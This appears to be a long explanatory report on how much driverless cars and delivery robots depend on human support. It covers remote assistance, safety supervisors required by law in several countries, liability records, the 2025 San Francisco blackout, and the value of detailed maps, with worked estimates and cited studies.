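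An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. Over about 50 million driverless miles, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study covers 2021 to 2024, so it does not cover the much larger fleet of 2026.

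Waymo's good record is not a reason to dismiss what happened on the freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's comparison with human drivers, with data to December 2025, used human crash rates for surface streets only. Crash counts also leave out cars that drive through a work zone without hitting anyone, even if they frighten the crew. Neither study measures how often human drivers enter closed lanes, which would be useful to know.

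Waymo's safety record doesn't settle the argument about human support, because the cars had remote assistants, depots and field crews behind them and drove only where Waymo judged them ready. Someone who believes in a deep constraint can accept every figure and say that people helped to produce it. But the cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where Waymo runs them, so the long tail of situations that nobody prepared them for doesn't make them more dangerous than human drivers there.

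### New does not mean unsolvable

The mathematics of the long tail counts how often a fleet meets something new. It treats every new situation as one that needs a person, and that is its weakest point. Let u be the chance that an encounter is of an unseen kind, and q the chance that the car cannot handle such a kind on its own. The rate at which new situations need human help is then:

u × q

Experience reduces u only slowly because of the power law. But q depends on how well the system reasons about things it has not met, and the power law does not limit how fast that can improve. If better software cut q from 50% to 1%, requests from new situations would fall fiftyfold. With a = 2, the fleet would need to drive 2,500 times as many miles to get the same reduction from experience alone.

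Human drivers show that a low q is possible. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 650,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drove that far in little more than a day in February 2026, and by the end of June it had driven over 400 times that distance. With a = 2, the person would therefore meet new kinds of situation about 20 times as often per mile as Waymo's cars do. Yet people hardly ever have to phone someone to ask how to get past a mattress in the road, because they already know what mattresses are and learned most of that outside driving.

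If software can acquire that sort of general understanding, people could have little to do even if the tail of rare cases is endless. Foundation models, large AI models trained on very broad data, are the obvious candidates. Koopman grants that they may help with rarer cases but doubts that they alone will make cars acceptably safe any time soon.

The way remote assistance works gives some reason to expect more from software. An assistant usually knows less about the scene than the car does. The video may be poor, and an assistant can't feel a bump or tell where a siren is coming from. Unless a colleague or the police have passed on new information, the assistant adds only a better understanding of the information the car already has. It is hard to see why a machine could never supply that understanding, though it would not be enough to fix a problem such as a flat tyre.

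This reply only partly answers Koopman's worry about overconfidence. A system that reasons well about most new situations may still misread a few without noticing, and it will not ask for help with those. But a remote assistant can't help when the car doesn't ask, so the remaining worry is an argument for better software or tighter limits on where cars may go.

Some of the questions on Koopman's list require someone to take responsibility as well as understand the situation. It is easy to see that a car could cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree, but somebody still has to decide that the car may break the rule, and answer for that decision if a cyclist was coming the other way.

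## The case that law and liability keep people in place

In Germany, a driverless car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must stop safely and wait for a person to decide whether it may go on, however well the car can assess the situation. A third explanation of human support is that much of it exists because rules, insurers or public opinion require a person, whatever the machine can do.

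### Germany's technical supervisor

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), Germany's road traffic act, has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Each vehicle needs a technical supervisor, defined as a natural person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres. If a car stops because it could continue only by breaking the rules, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it does not endanger traffic. For some other problems, the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if doing so would put people at risk.

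Nobody has to watch the car constantly, and the Act sets no limit on the number of cars per supervisor. Software could lawfully work out the manoeuvre and assemble the evidence for it, but only a natural person could give the release.

The supervisor is also likely to be expensive. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which fills in the Act's details, requires supervisors to have an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. They may delegate to people with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, so an engineer need not answer every request. But after a car reaches a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate and document the cause before letting it drive on.

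The expense may encourage firms to build cars that need help less often, but these rules would still require a firm to have someone available to help. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for technical supervision to become workable as services grow.

The regulation covers depot work too. Each day before service, the vehicle's keeper must arrange a test drive and then a check of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. If this took 15 minutes per car, a fleet of 4,000 would need 1,000 hours of work a day. A full inspection follows every 90 days. A machine might take the measurements, but the people responsible must be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with three years in the motor trade.

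### Looser rules in California and Britain, a fixed ratio in China

California has required a communication link between a driverless car and a remote operator since it first allowed such cars in April 2018. The link must carry the car's location and status and let the operator talk with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). AB 1777, a 2024 state law, added requirements for a telephone line for the emergency services and for a remote operator who can immobilise the car and who must be a human, not software.

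None of these duties requires a firm to advise its cars on driving. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8* applies the state's standards for remote staff to any manufacturer "that provides remote operations support", so it regulates that support but doesn't require it. Under that wording, a firm could let software decide whether to pass a double-parked van, as long as a person could still talk to the passengers and immobilise the car.

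California's rules have also moved away from assuming that a person is monitoring the vehicle. The 2018 rules defined a test vehicle as one that a test driver or remote operator had to supervise continuously. The California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), a draft from January, instead describes a vehicle that can operate without a person's control or monitoring. If the DMV has safety concerns, it can still order a firm to put a test driver or support worker back in its cars.

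Trucks attract more political pressure. In 2023 California's legislature passed a bill to stop heavy trucks from running without a person on board, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Mishra, 2026). The April 2026 rules let these trucks run with no one on board, but only after 500,000 test miles with a driver. Commercial service requires another 500,000 test miles without one.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a car that travels with nobody in charge on board to have a licensed operator, which can be a company. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on the journey. The Act does not count a car as driving itself if an individual is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. It leaves the operator's detailed duties to regulations, so software could in principle do much of the work unless those regulations require a person. The government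 planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

China, by contrast, has set a fixed ratio. Trial guidelines issued by its Ministry of Transport in December 2023 let fully driverless taxis run with remote safety staff if the city government agrees, but require at least one staff member for every three cars. Software can't fill these posts because the rule requires people. At that ratio, a fleet of 4,000 cars would need 1,333 people on duty at a time, compared with about 93 at Waymo's ratio of February 2026. The operator Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was aiming for 30 cars per remote assistant, so either cities allow more cars per person than the guidelines do or the two figures refer to different jobs.

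### What Zoox had to promise

Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so it needs an exemption from American vehicle standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has attached conditions about staff to these exemptions.

NHTSA (2025) first allowed Zoox to demonstrate the car to the public without charging fares, under 28 conditions. The cars could run only while a trained remote assistant was on duty, attentive at all times and ready to make each car stop, stay stopped or pull over. Field staff had to be available to go to any car, and Zoox could use remote driving only for recovery and other brief moves. Software could not replace the assistant, because NHTSA's letter uses definitions from an industry standard in which a human provides remote assistance.

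Each month, Zoox also had to report to NHTSA every unplanned input from a person, including simple confirmations. At the time, Zoox and six other firms were refusing to tell Senator Markey how often their vehicles received human help.

The exemption for commercial service came in July 2026. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles in each of two years and requires all remote operators to be in the United States (Carrier Management, 2026). According to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, trained assistants must be available at all times, and NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger. But NHTSA (2026) set the operating conditions in authorisations that it can update as the technology matures, so it could relax the staffing condition without a new law.

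No federal law requires the whole industry to use remote assistance. In a February letter to the firms, Markey (2026) wrote that only Florida required remote operators to be in the country, and that no federal or state law explicitly required them to be sober on duty. Markey is working on a bill to regulate remote operators, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. NHTSA is also updating its non-binding guidance on remote assistance.

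Two wider proposals focus on the vehicle's safety. The draft BUILD 250 Act would require a documented argument that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver, including evidence that it can reach a minimal risk condition. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would establish federal safety standards, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Under a law based only on how safely a vehicle performs, software could replace the remote assistant once the evidence was good enough. Baker Donelson says the efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

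### A record of care

A firm might keep people even where no rule requires them, because they could help it defend itself in court after a crash. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the firm took reasonable care. In the case of the fallen tree and the cyclist, the firm could show this more easily if a trained person had looked at the scene and approved the move than if the software had decided alone. The approval has some value to the firm even if it never changes what the car does.

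A record of human approval could easily be worth more than it costs. Suppose that one doubtful manoeuvre in a million leads to a serious claim, and that the record reduces the expected payout by $1 million. The record is then worth $1 per manoeuvre, about six times the cost of a remote request (roughly 17 cents). Both inputs are guesses, but at the same claim rate the record would cover its cost if it reduced the payout by only $170,000.

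German law requires such a record. The keeper must store the number and times of released manoeuvres, along with commands sent to the car from outside. Anyone who needs the data to pursue or defend a claim after a crash can demand it. Keepers must also buy extra liability insurance to cover the technical supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021).

But the record can hurt the firm too. When a remote assistant gives wrong information, as in the school-bus case, the log shows an employee's mistake, and the injured person's lawyers can ask how tired, well trained or far away that employee was. A record of care also helps less where liability does not depend on care. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable without fault up to a cap, so the record matters mainly for claims above the cap. A firm that trusted its software more than its assistants might decide it would be safer in court without them.

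### The observer in the cab

Trucking offers the clearest case of a person kept on board for another company's reasons. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, announced that an observer would sit in the driver's seat. PACCAR, the truck's maker, had requested the observer because the truck contained certain prototype parts. Urmson wrote that Aurora was confident the truck could operate safely without the observer, and that the automated system would still do all the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong.

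PACCAR's stated reason concerned the parts, so the case doesn't prove that it was worried about being sued. But it shows that a business partner can put a person back in a vehicle even when the developer thinks nobody is needed there. Aurora later planned to run trucks from another maker, International, without an observer in 2026. If Aurora can remove the observer by changing the truck but not the driving system, the observer wasn't needed for the driving.

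Observers are an expensive way to provide reassurance. At an assumed $30 an hour and 60 mph, one costs 50 cents a mile, about eight times the estimate for Waymo's remote assistants. A firm can afford that on a few trucks to satisfy a supplier, but using observers on thousands would defeat much of the purpose of driverless freight. Remote staff are cheap enough for a firm to keep indefinitely for legal reassurance.

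### Did the rules or the help come first?

If law were the main reason for human support, firms should have used little of it before the law required it. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. Arizona's rules required the cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition but did not require anyone to advise them. Markey's letter also cites a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo remote operator described intervening about 30 times a day.

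California's history is less clear, because no driverless car has ever operated lawfully there without a link to a remote operator. But a firm could meet the 2018 rule requiring that link with staff who knew where the cars were and could talk to passengers. Waymo's assistants also answer questions about driving, which the rule did not require.

The Zoox conditions suggest the rules partly followed the firms' practice. Zoox's application for the 2025 exemption described remote assistants who would monitor the service, and NHTSA then made their presence a condition. The regulator may have required people partly because the cars needed them. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency was satisfied with the vehicle's equipment but still wanted to make sure that the driving system would "operate appropriately".

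Law better explains why people might stay after they are no longer needed. If driverless cars in Germany stopped needing advice, the Act would still require a technical supervisor for each one until parliament changed it. The number of supervisors in Germany, or of remote safety staff in a Chinese city that enforces the ratio, is therefore weaker evidence of how much human support the technology needs than the number of assistants Waymo chooses to employ in Arizona.

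A legal duty would bind no one in a world without people, so this part of the dependence is not a deep constraint. The law can still affect how the car behaves. German law requires a car to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when it loses the radio link to its supervisor. If the people and their network disappeared, a car built to that rule would stop even if it could drive on, and it would stay stopped until something changed its software.

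## Whether cars need the remote advice they ask for

Even where no law requires a remote assistant, a driverless car may stop and request help from one because its software has not determined what to do next. The assistant's answer might be essential or might only save a few seconds, depending on what the car asked and what it would have done without a reply.

### One request from start to finish

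Motional's letter to Senator Markey describes a typical case in which a robotaxi reaches a pick-up area where someone has set out unusual traffic controls. The ADS detects that the layout is ambiguous, stops the car safely and sends a request to the firm's centre in Las Vegas, with the context and its own plan.

At Waymo, software sends each request to an available agent certified for that type of question. The simplest requests are to check whether someone is still in the car or has left a mess. Harder ones are for a way around an obstacle.

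The agent works from a screen. Motional's agents see through the car's outside cameras and sensors but cannot see into the cabin. Zoox's agents also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what the ADS intends to do. What the agent sees is always slightly out of date. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Motional's data takes about 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and the reply takes about 80 to get back. A car doing 40 mph travels 22 feet in that time. The delay matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice than when someone is driving the car remotely.

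The agent in Las Vegas can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as making two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked lane instead of waiting for the lane to clear. Tesla's staff have more options, and can move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination.

The ADS then checks the answer against what its sensors currently detect, and does not proceed if something is in the way. In Waymo's example, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up to make room, and the assistant proposed that it rejoin traffic.

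If no answer comes, the automated driving system keeps looking for a solution and drives on if it finds one. Otherwise, it follows the default its company chose. Aurora's trucks pull off the road. Waymo's cars pull over after a collision, whether or not a person confirms it, but in December 2025 some waited at dark traffic signals for a reply.

### Three kinds of request

Requests differ in how much the person adds:

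| Kind of request | What the person supplies | Example | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A yes or no | Is it safe to cross at this dark signal? | The car waits or acts on its own plan |
| Suggested path | A route the ADS has not chosen | Two lane changes around a blocked lane | The car waits for the way to clear |
| Freeing a stuck vehicle | Small movements or direct control | Backing a car out of a dead end | The car stays put until a crew arrives |

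Confirmations should be the easiest kind of advice to do without, because the ADS already has a plan and the firm could let it go ahead. When the car needs a path, it may have no plan, or only one that its engineers do not allow it to carry out alone. In that situation, May Mobility's agents approve or suggest moves that may take the car outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. They give permission as well as help interpreting the scene, and a firm can change what it permits the car to do without improving how well the software interprets the scene.

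By the time staff have to free a stuck vehicle, ordinary advice has usually failed.

### Requests that settle themselves

Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers, so those requests are poor evidence that the cars depend on people. Because agents answer within seconds on average, most of these cars needed little more than a moment, perhaps for the van in front to pull away or for a few more camera frames to make clear what an object was.

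The requests that agents answer are better evidence of whether cars need advice, but Waymo doesn't publish their outcomes. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 requests end without an agent's answer. If agents approve the car's own plan in 90 of the other 100, they change what the car does in 1% of all requests. If they change the plan in all 100, the share is 10%. Assuming one request every 30 miles, Waymo's fleet would have made about 133,000 requests a week in February 2026. Agents would have changed a car's plan roughly 1,300 to 13,000 times a week.

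Counting even those cases would overstate the need for people. Some of the cars would have found a way through after another five minutes, though the wait would have annoyed the passenger and held up traffic. A firm could measure this by withholding answers from a random sample of low-risk requests and recording how long the cars stay stuck.

If an Aurora truck asks for advice and pulls off the freeway because nobody replies, it is safe but its load is late. Interiano writes that Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day and night shifts to support driverless runs around the clock. A firm would arrange such shifts if its trucks often needed advice, but it might also do so if they rarely did, since one late load could cost more than a night's wages.

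### Why the blackout jammed the queue

San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 is the best evidence on whether cars need the confirmations they ask for, because Waymo's cars faced the same situation so often in one day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but some still asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

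Waymo had set up these checks out of caution, according to its statement, reposted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025). IoT Insider adds that the blackout exposed the limits of procedures Waymo had designed during its early deployment. In a small fleet, an extra check takes very little staff time. Waymo kept the check as the fleet grew, and during the blackout too many cars requested one at once.

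A queue like this grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 168 arrive each minute, 20% more than that, the backlog grows by 28 a minute. After half an hour, 840 requests are waiting, and a car that then asks for help will wait six minutes at a junction. The staffing figure is from February 2026 and the other inputs are guesses, but any fixed number of staff would fall behind in the same way.

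Waymo's remedy was to reduce how often its cars request advice. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company had announced a fleet-wide update to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update gives the ADS more context about the outage, which helps it distinguish a power cut across a whole district from a single dark signal, which might mean that a camera has missed a light.

For this question, at least, the human check was largely a precaution that Waymo could relax. It may still have been useful, because crossing a four-way stop means working out who will go first, and drivers in a blackout don't always follow the rule. To measure the benefit, Waymo would have to compare near misses in crossings with and without a confirmation. Its account of the blackout doesn't include that comparison.

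### Whether cars ask less often over time

The reported fall in Waymo's requests per mile comes without a starting rate, a current rate or dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate halved or fell a hundredfold.

The share of Motional's requests that were about static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% today. Unless total requests per mile have risen fifteenfold, the company's cars now need less help with static obstacles than they did. Suppose that in 2022 they made 100 requests over some distance, 90 of them about static obstacles. For 90 such requests to be only 6% of the total today, the cars would have to make 1,500 requests over the same distance.

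Motional attributes the improvement to better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. It also says that paths reviewed by its agents can become training data, which may prevent some future requests. That should work best for frequent problems, and static obstacles were Motional's most common one. However, Motional's cars typically still have a supervisor on board, so the figures may not apply to a driverless service.

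Delivery robots in Seoul provide the clearest published trend, although the figures come from a company announcement and the task is much easier than driving a car. Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, began using four robots in the Gangnam district in February 2025 and now has more than 20. The robots cover 99.2% of their total distance without human help, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level.

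The share of distance is a poor guide to how many deliveries needed help. If a round trip averages two kilometres (an assumed figure), 0.8% of it is 16 metres. A person could reach that average by helping with one 16-metre crossing on every trip, or by taking a robot 160 metres on one trip in ten.

The total amount of help has also grown. The robots now cover more than 7,000 kilometres a month, compared with 56 at the start, and the average distance per order has risen by 17%, which implies roughly 107 times as many deliveries. Each delivery needs an eighth as many interventions as before, so people now step in about 13 times as often in total.

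Yet Woowa needs no more operators than before. Each can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three at first. The company attributes the gain to a change in its monitoring system. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, but the system now assigns them a task only when a robot needs help. Much of the early labour was watching, so the improved ratio partly reflects better use of operators' time and, taken alone, would overstate how much the robots' driving has improved.

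A delivery robot can also stop almost anywhere on a pavement without putting anyone in much danger. Stopping a car on a busy road is riskier, so its designers have a stronger reason to make it request remote advice early.

### Driving a stuck car from a desk

Tesla's Cybercab is the strongest evidence that some cars need more than advice. The two-seat robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, and it began carrying paying passengers in Austin in September 2026. On 3 December, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the lack of controls was slowing sales to the public, because an owner has no simple way to take over if the car gets stuck.

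When a Cybercab gets stuck, a Tesla operator currently connects to it and drives it remotely, according to Pappas (2026) in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*. 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage, says Musk compared this to driving a radio-controlled car and said it would be dangerous to open the function to everyone on the internet. Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, reports that Tesla is writing software that will let owners rescue their own cars, and that Musk said it should arrive in a week or two.

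Tesla limits its remote drivers to 10 mph. They must start from a standstill, after the system checks the connection quality and the car's health. The low speed limit makes sense given the delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. With Motional's combined delay of 380 milliseconds, a car at 10 mph would travel about six feet between an event and the arrival of a command, even if the operator reacted instantly.

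Musk's remarks show that Cybercabs sometimes get stuck in positions that their software does not get them out of, but not how often. The fleet is also only a few months old. Waymo's fleet is much larger and older, and as of February 2026 nobody had used its tool for creeping a stopped car out of a fast lane except in training. But that tool covers only one situation, and a Waymo field worker can get into a stuck car and drive it away.

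The missing steering wheel partly explains why Tesla uses remote driving, since nobody can rescue the car in the usual way, by getting in and driving it. But a car without a wheel need not have a remote driver. Zoox's robotaxi has no wheel either, and Zoox told Markey that its remote staff do not drive it. They assess the scene or suggest a path, and the ADS carries out the movement.

A remote operator who drives a stuck Cybercab uses the car's own cameras and motors. The operator adds a plan and permission to try something the ADS would not do alone, such as reversing a long way down a narrow lane. Better planning software with wider permissions could in principle do the same, unless the car has a flat tyre or a wheel in a ditch.

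### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistants make mistakes too. In a case that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, a Waymo car acted on wrong information from a remote assistant and passed a stopped school bus while students were boarding.

All seven firms had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office asks why this car did not, and whether a slow connection or an assistant without an American driving licence contributed.

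A simpler possible explanation is that the ADS can check some kinds of advice much better than others. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked lorry, the sensors detect the lorry and the car rejects the path. But if the car asks a factual question because its own reading is uncertain, it has little to check the answer against and is less able to catch a mistake. A plan to pass a school bus can look safe to a system that is checking for collisions when nobody is standing in the lane.

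It could still weigh the answer instead of obeying it. Suppose the sensors put the chance that the stop sign is out at 95%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. An assistant replies that the sign is not out. The chance that it is out after all is:

(0.95 × 0.02) / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%

These numbers are invented, but they show how an answer from a usually reliable assistant can leave far too much doubt for a car to drive past children. A cautious system would keep the car where it was or check with a second person. Cars would then wait more, and a firm that set its cars to treat every answer as doubtful would get little use out of its assistants.

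The car relied on a person for a judgement that drivers make every day, which suggests that it could not make that judgement well enough alone. But the person got it wrong, so a replacement for human advice could be an improvement without being perfect.

### Software in the remote seat

Software seems able to take over remote assistance, since human assistants get their information on a screen and answer by clicking or drawing a line. The natural candidate is a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in words. It could process the camera views and the car's question, then approve the car's plan or propose another.

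The firms already have most of what they would need to evaluate a model as a remote adviser, since they could give it the same tests as their staff. Waymo tests its trainees on playbacks of real recorded events and judges its agents on correctness and handling time. Tesla's senior assistants audit a random sample of past requests to check whether the operator did the right thing. May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations.

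If yes is the right answer to 95% of confirmation requests, a program that always says yes scores 95% and makes every dangerous mistake. A useful test would therefore count wrong permissions to go separately from wrong orders to wait, and would leave out requests that cars resolve on their own. It would also need simulation, because a recording shows only what followed the answer a person actually gave.

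Dangerous errors should be rare, so the test must be large. If a model makes no dangerous errors in n independent cases, its true rate of such errors is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is under one in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases with no dangerous errors. At the assumed rate of one request every 30 miles, Waymo's February 2026 fleet would have made 30,000 requests in less than two days, though experts would need much longer to establish the right answers.

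Outsiders can't run this test, and they don't know what score would be good enough. None of the seven firms gave Markey an error rate for its human assistants, and none described software answering requests in their place. A good result on general driving questions would not substitute for the test, because remote requests come from moments when a capable driving system was already unsure.

A model might also make the same mistakes as the car. Suppose the car would choose wrongly in 5% of requests and the remote assistant in 2%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.1% of requests. If the assistant is wrong only when the car is too, both are wrong in 2%, or 20 times as many. Two models trained on the same firm's driving data could easily share weaknesses. People can also share the car's weaknesses when the video is poor, but they didn't learn to see from that data.

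Software would have a clear advantage over staff in a blackout, because a firm with enough computers could run more copies of the model within minutes and prevent the queue at the junctions. The firm could also start with a mixed system, in which the model answers requests when its confidence is high and passes the rest to people. If the model handled 90% of requests and the rest took four times as long as the average request does now, the firm would still need 40% of its present staff.

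A firm with a model good enough to do a remote adviser's job might prefer to put it in the car, where it would not depend on a radio link. Delivery robots are an early example of better on-board software reducing the need for help. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the American firm Serve Robotics replaced hand-written navigation rules with a single learned model. Serve says the early rollout cut its supervisors' interventions by a third. The largest models may need more computing power than a car can carry, which would keep them in a data centre for now, but a stopped car can wait a few seconds for an answer.

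## Whether driverless vehicles need detailed maps

A fleet that never used remote assistants might still depend on the people who make its maps. Their work helps every car in the fleet before it sets out, while a remote assistant helps one car after it has run into a problem.

### What the map adds to the sensors

A detailed map usually has two layers. Motional describes a geometric layer of physical shapes, such as kerbs, buildings and overpasses, and a semantic layer on top with driving lanes, road boundaries and traffic lights. Waymo's *Building maps for a self-driving car* (2016) also lists the height of kerbs, the width of junctions and the exact position of stop signs.

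The ADS first uses the map to find out where it is. Satellite positioning can be several feet out, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane, and the signal can weaken. So the ADS starts from a rough position and adjusts it until the shapes its sensors measure line up with the stored ones. In a simple version, it looks for the position and heading x that makes this sum as small as possible:

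Σ ‖T(x)zᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here zᵢ is a point measured from the car, T(x) converts it to map coordinates assuming the car is at x, and mᵢ is the nearest matching point on the map. Brad Ideas' *Many different approaches to Robocar Mapping* describes systems that match cracks and repairs in the road surface, which is very accurate until fresh snow covers them. Other systems match poles, signs and buildings.

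Once the ADS knows its position, it can look up on a map what lies beyond its view. A car leaving a freeway at 65 mph needs about 590 feet to slow gently to 25 mph for a bend. If it first detects the bend from 300 feet away, it must brake about twice as hard. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) lists earlier slowing as a benefit of a map, but warns that a wrong map can lead to unsafe decisions because several parts of the driving system rely on it.

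A map also helps a car detect when something is missing. If a lorry has knocked down a stop sign, a car with a map still has a record that it should stop there, while a car without one must infer this from the layout of the junction.

Waymo's crash record fits the idea that maps help most with the fixed parts of a road. In an earlier version of its comparison with human drivers, Waymo counted two injury crashes that involved only its own car, against 46 expected of human drivers. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, with 57 against an expected 102. But some human drivers leave the road because they are drunk or asleep, so maps can't be the only reason Waymo's cars have fewer single-car crashes.

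### Driving without a detailed map

Tesla and the British developer Wayve use ordinary navigation maps to choose a route but rely mainly on live sensing to find lanes and signals. Some systems of this kind build a temporary map of their surroundings as they drive, while others plan a path directly from sensor data.

A temporary map contains only what the sensors can detect at that moment. In an example from *AMap* (2025), the system failed to map a ramp ahead correctly and planned a dangerous path straight on. The map can also change from one instant to the next. In an example from *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025), the lane divider vanished from a car's map as the car was preparing to overtake on the right, and the planner could no longer choose confidently between changing lanes and going straight on.

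A basic navigation map can help with this, but an incomplete one can make the result less accurate. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combines a navigation map with live sensor data to build a detailed map. Its developers randomly deleted lines from the navigation map to imitate outdated data. Once more than 70% of the lines were missing, the system mapped the road less accurately than with no navigation map, because it had learned to leave out roads that its sensors could detect but the navigation map lacked. Deleting 10% of the lines during training made the system more robust and reduced accuracy only slightly when the navigation map was complete. The test measured map-building, not driving, and did not cover lanes that the navigation map wrongly shows as open.

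### A lane closed overnight

If a road crew closes a lane ten minutes before a robotaxi arrives, the vehicle's map may still show the lane as open.

A map-based car can still find its position, because the kerbs and buildings have not moved. Its sensors pick up some cones, and the ADS has to decide whether they close the lane or merely stand beside it. If p is the chance of a closure before the car senses anything, and the sensor readings are L times as likely with the lane closed as with it open, the chance that the lane is closed is:

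(p × L) / (p × L + 1 − p)

If one lane in 1,000 is closed on a typical night and L is 2,000, the chance that this lane is closed is 67%, and the car should move over. But if the engineers have given the map so much weight that the system uses a closure rate of one lane in 100,000, the same cones give a chance of just 2%, and the car may drive into the closure. The harm comes from giving an old map too much weight, and engineers can reduce that weight as the map ages.

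A car without a detailed map can still make the same mistake, even though it has no stored lane that conflicts with the cones. Its software learned from driving data in which nearly every lane was open, so it may give too little weight to weak evidence of a closure. The car also has no record of where the remaining lanes lead, which matters if the cones direct traffic across the painted lines.

With or without a detailed map, the first car to reach a road closure must recognise it itself, because no other car can have reported it. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026 despite their detailed maps, although it is unclear whether an outdated map contributed. Even a car that relies on a map must therefore be able to drive short stretches without a correct one. The disagreement is about whether it could do so all the time.

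### What a map is worth in tests

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) tested how well a driving model could plan using stored information instead of cameras. The researchers, at the car-parts maker Bosch, replaced a planner's camera input with a detailed map, with information saved from earlier drives through the same place, or with nothing. Every version still received data on the car's own motion and whether to turn. They tested the planner on two versions of NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, in which it chooses a path for the next four seconds and earns points for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress.

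| Input besides the car's own motion and route | NAVSIMv1 score | NAVSIMv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 |
| Impressions from earlier drives | 91.1 | 45.0 |
| Detailed map | 86.6 | 40.8 |
| Nothing | 72.9 | 28.3 |

With the map alone, the planner recovered about two-thirds of the performance it lost without cameras. Löwens and colleagues treat this as a warning about the benchmark rather than as strong support for maps. Four seconds is so short that a planner can score well by driving cautiously along a known road and ignoring the traffic. On Bench2Drive, a simulator with longer routes and more demanding traffic, the planner completed 30.5% of routes with cameras, 9.5% with stored impressions and 2.4% with neither.

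The experiment shows that a map can't replace live sensing, which nobody in the industry disputes, but not how much a map adds to good sensors. To measure that, a firm such as Waymo would have to switch off the map in some of its cars, with a person at the wheel, and compare them with the rest of the fleet on the same streets.

Löwens and colleagues also tested whether a mapless driving model might memorise the streets of the city it was trained on, which would give it a hidden map. They removed every Pittsburgh drive from the training data and tested the camera-based planner in Pittsburgh. Its score rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7. In a similar test with two simulated towns, the share of routes it completed rose from 24.1% to 27.7%. At least for this planner, memorised streets probably don't explain the results.

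### Cities the car has never seen

Wayve has tried the same thing on real roads. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes how the company took one model through 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without detailed maps or retraining. Its test fleet had never driven in 62% of the cities, and it had no data from any source for 14%, or about 13 cities. The cars drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. By February 2026 the number of cities had passed 500, according to a release from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor.

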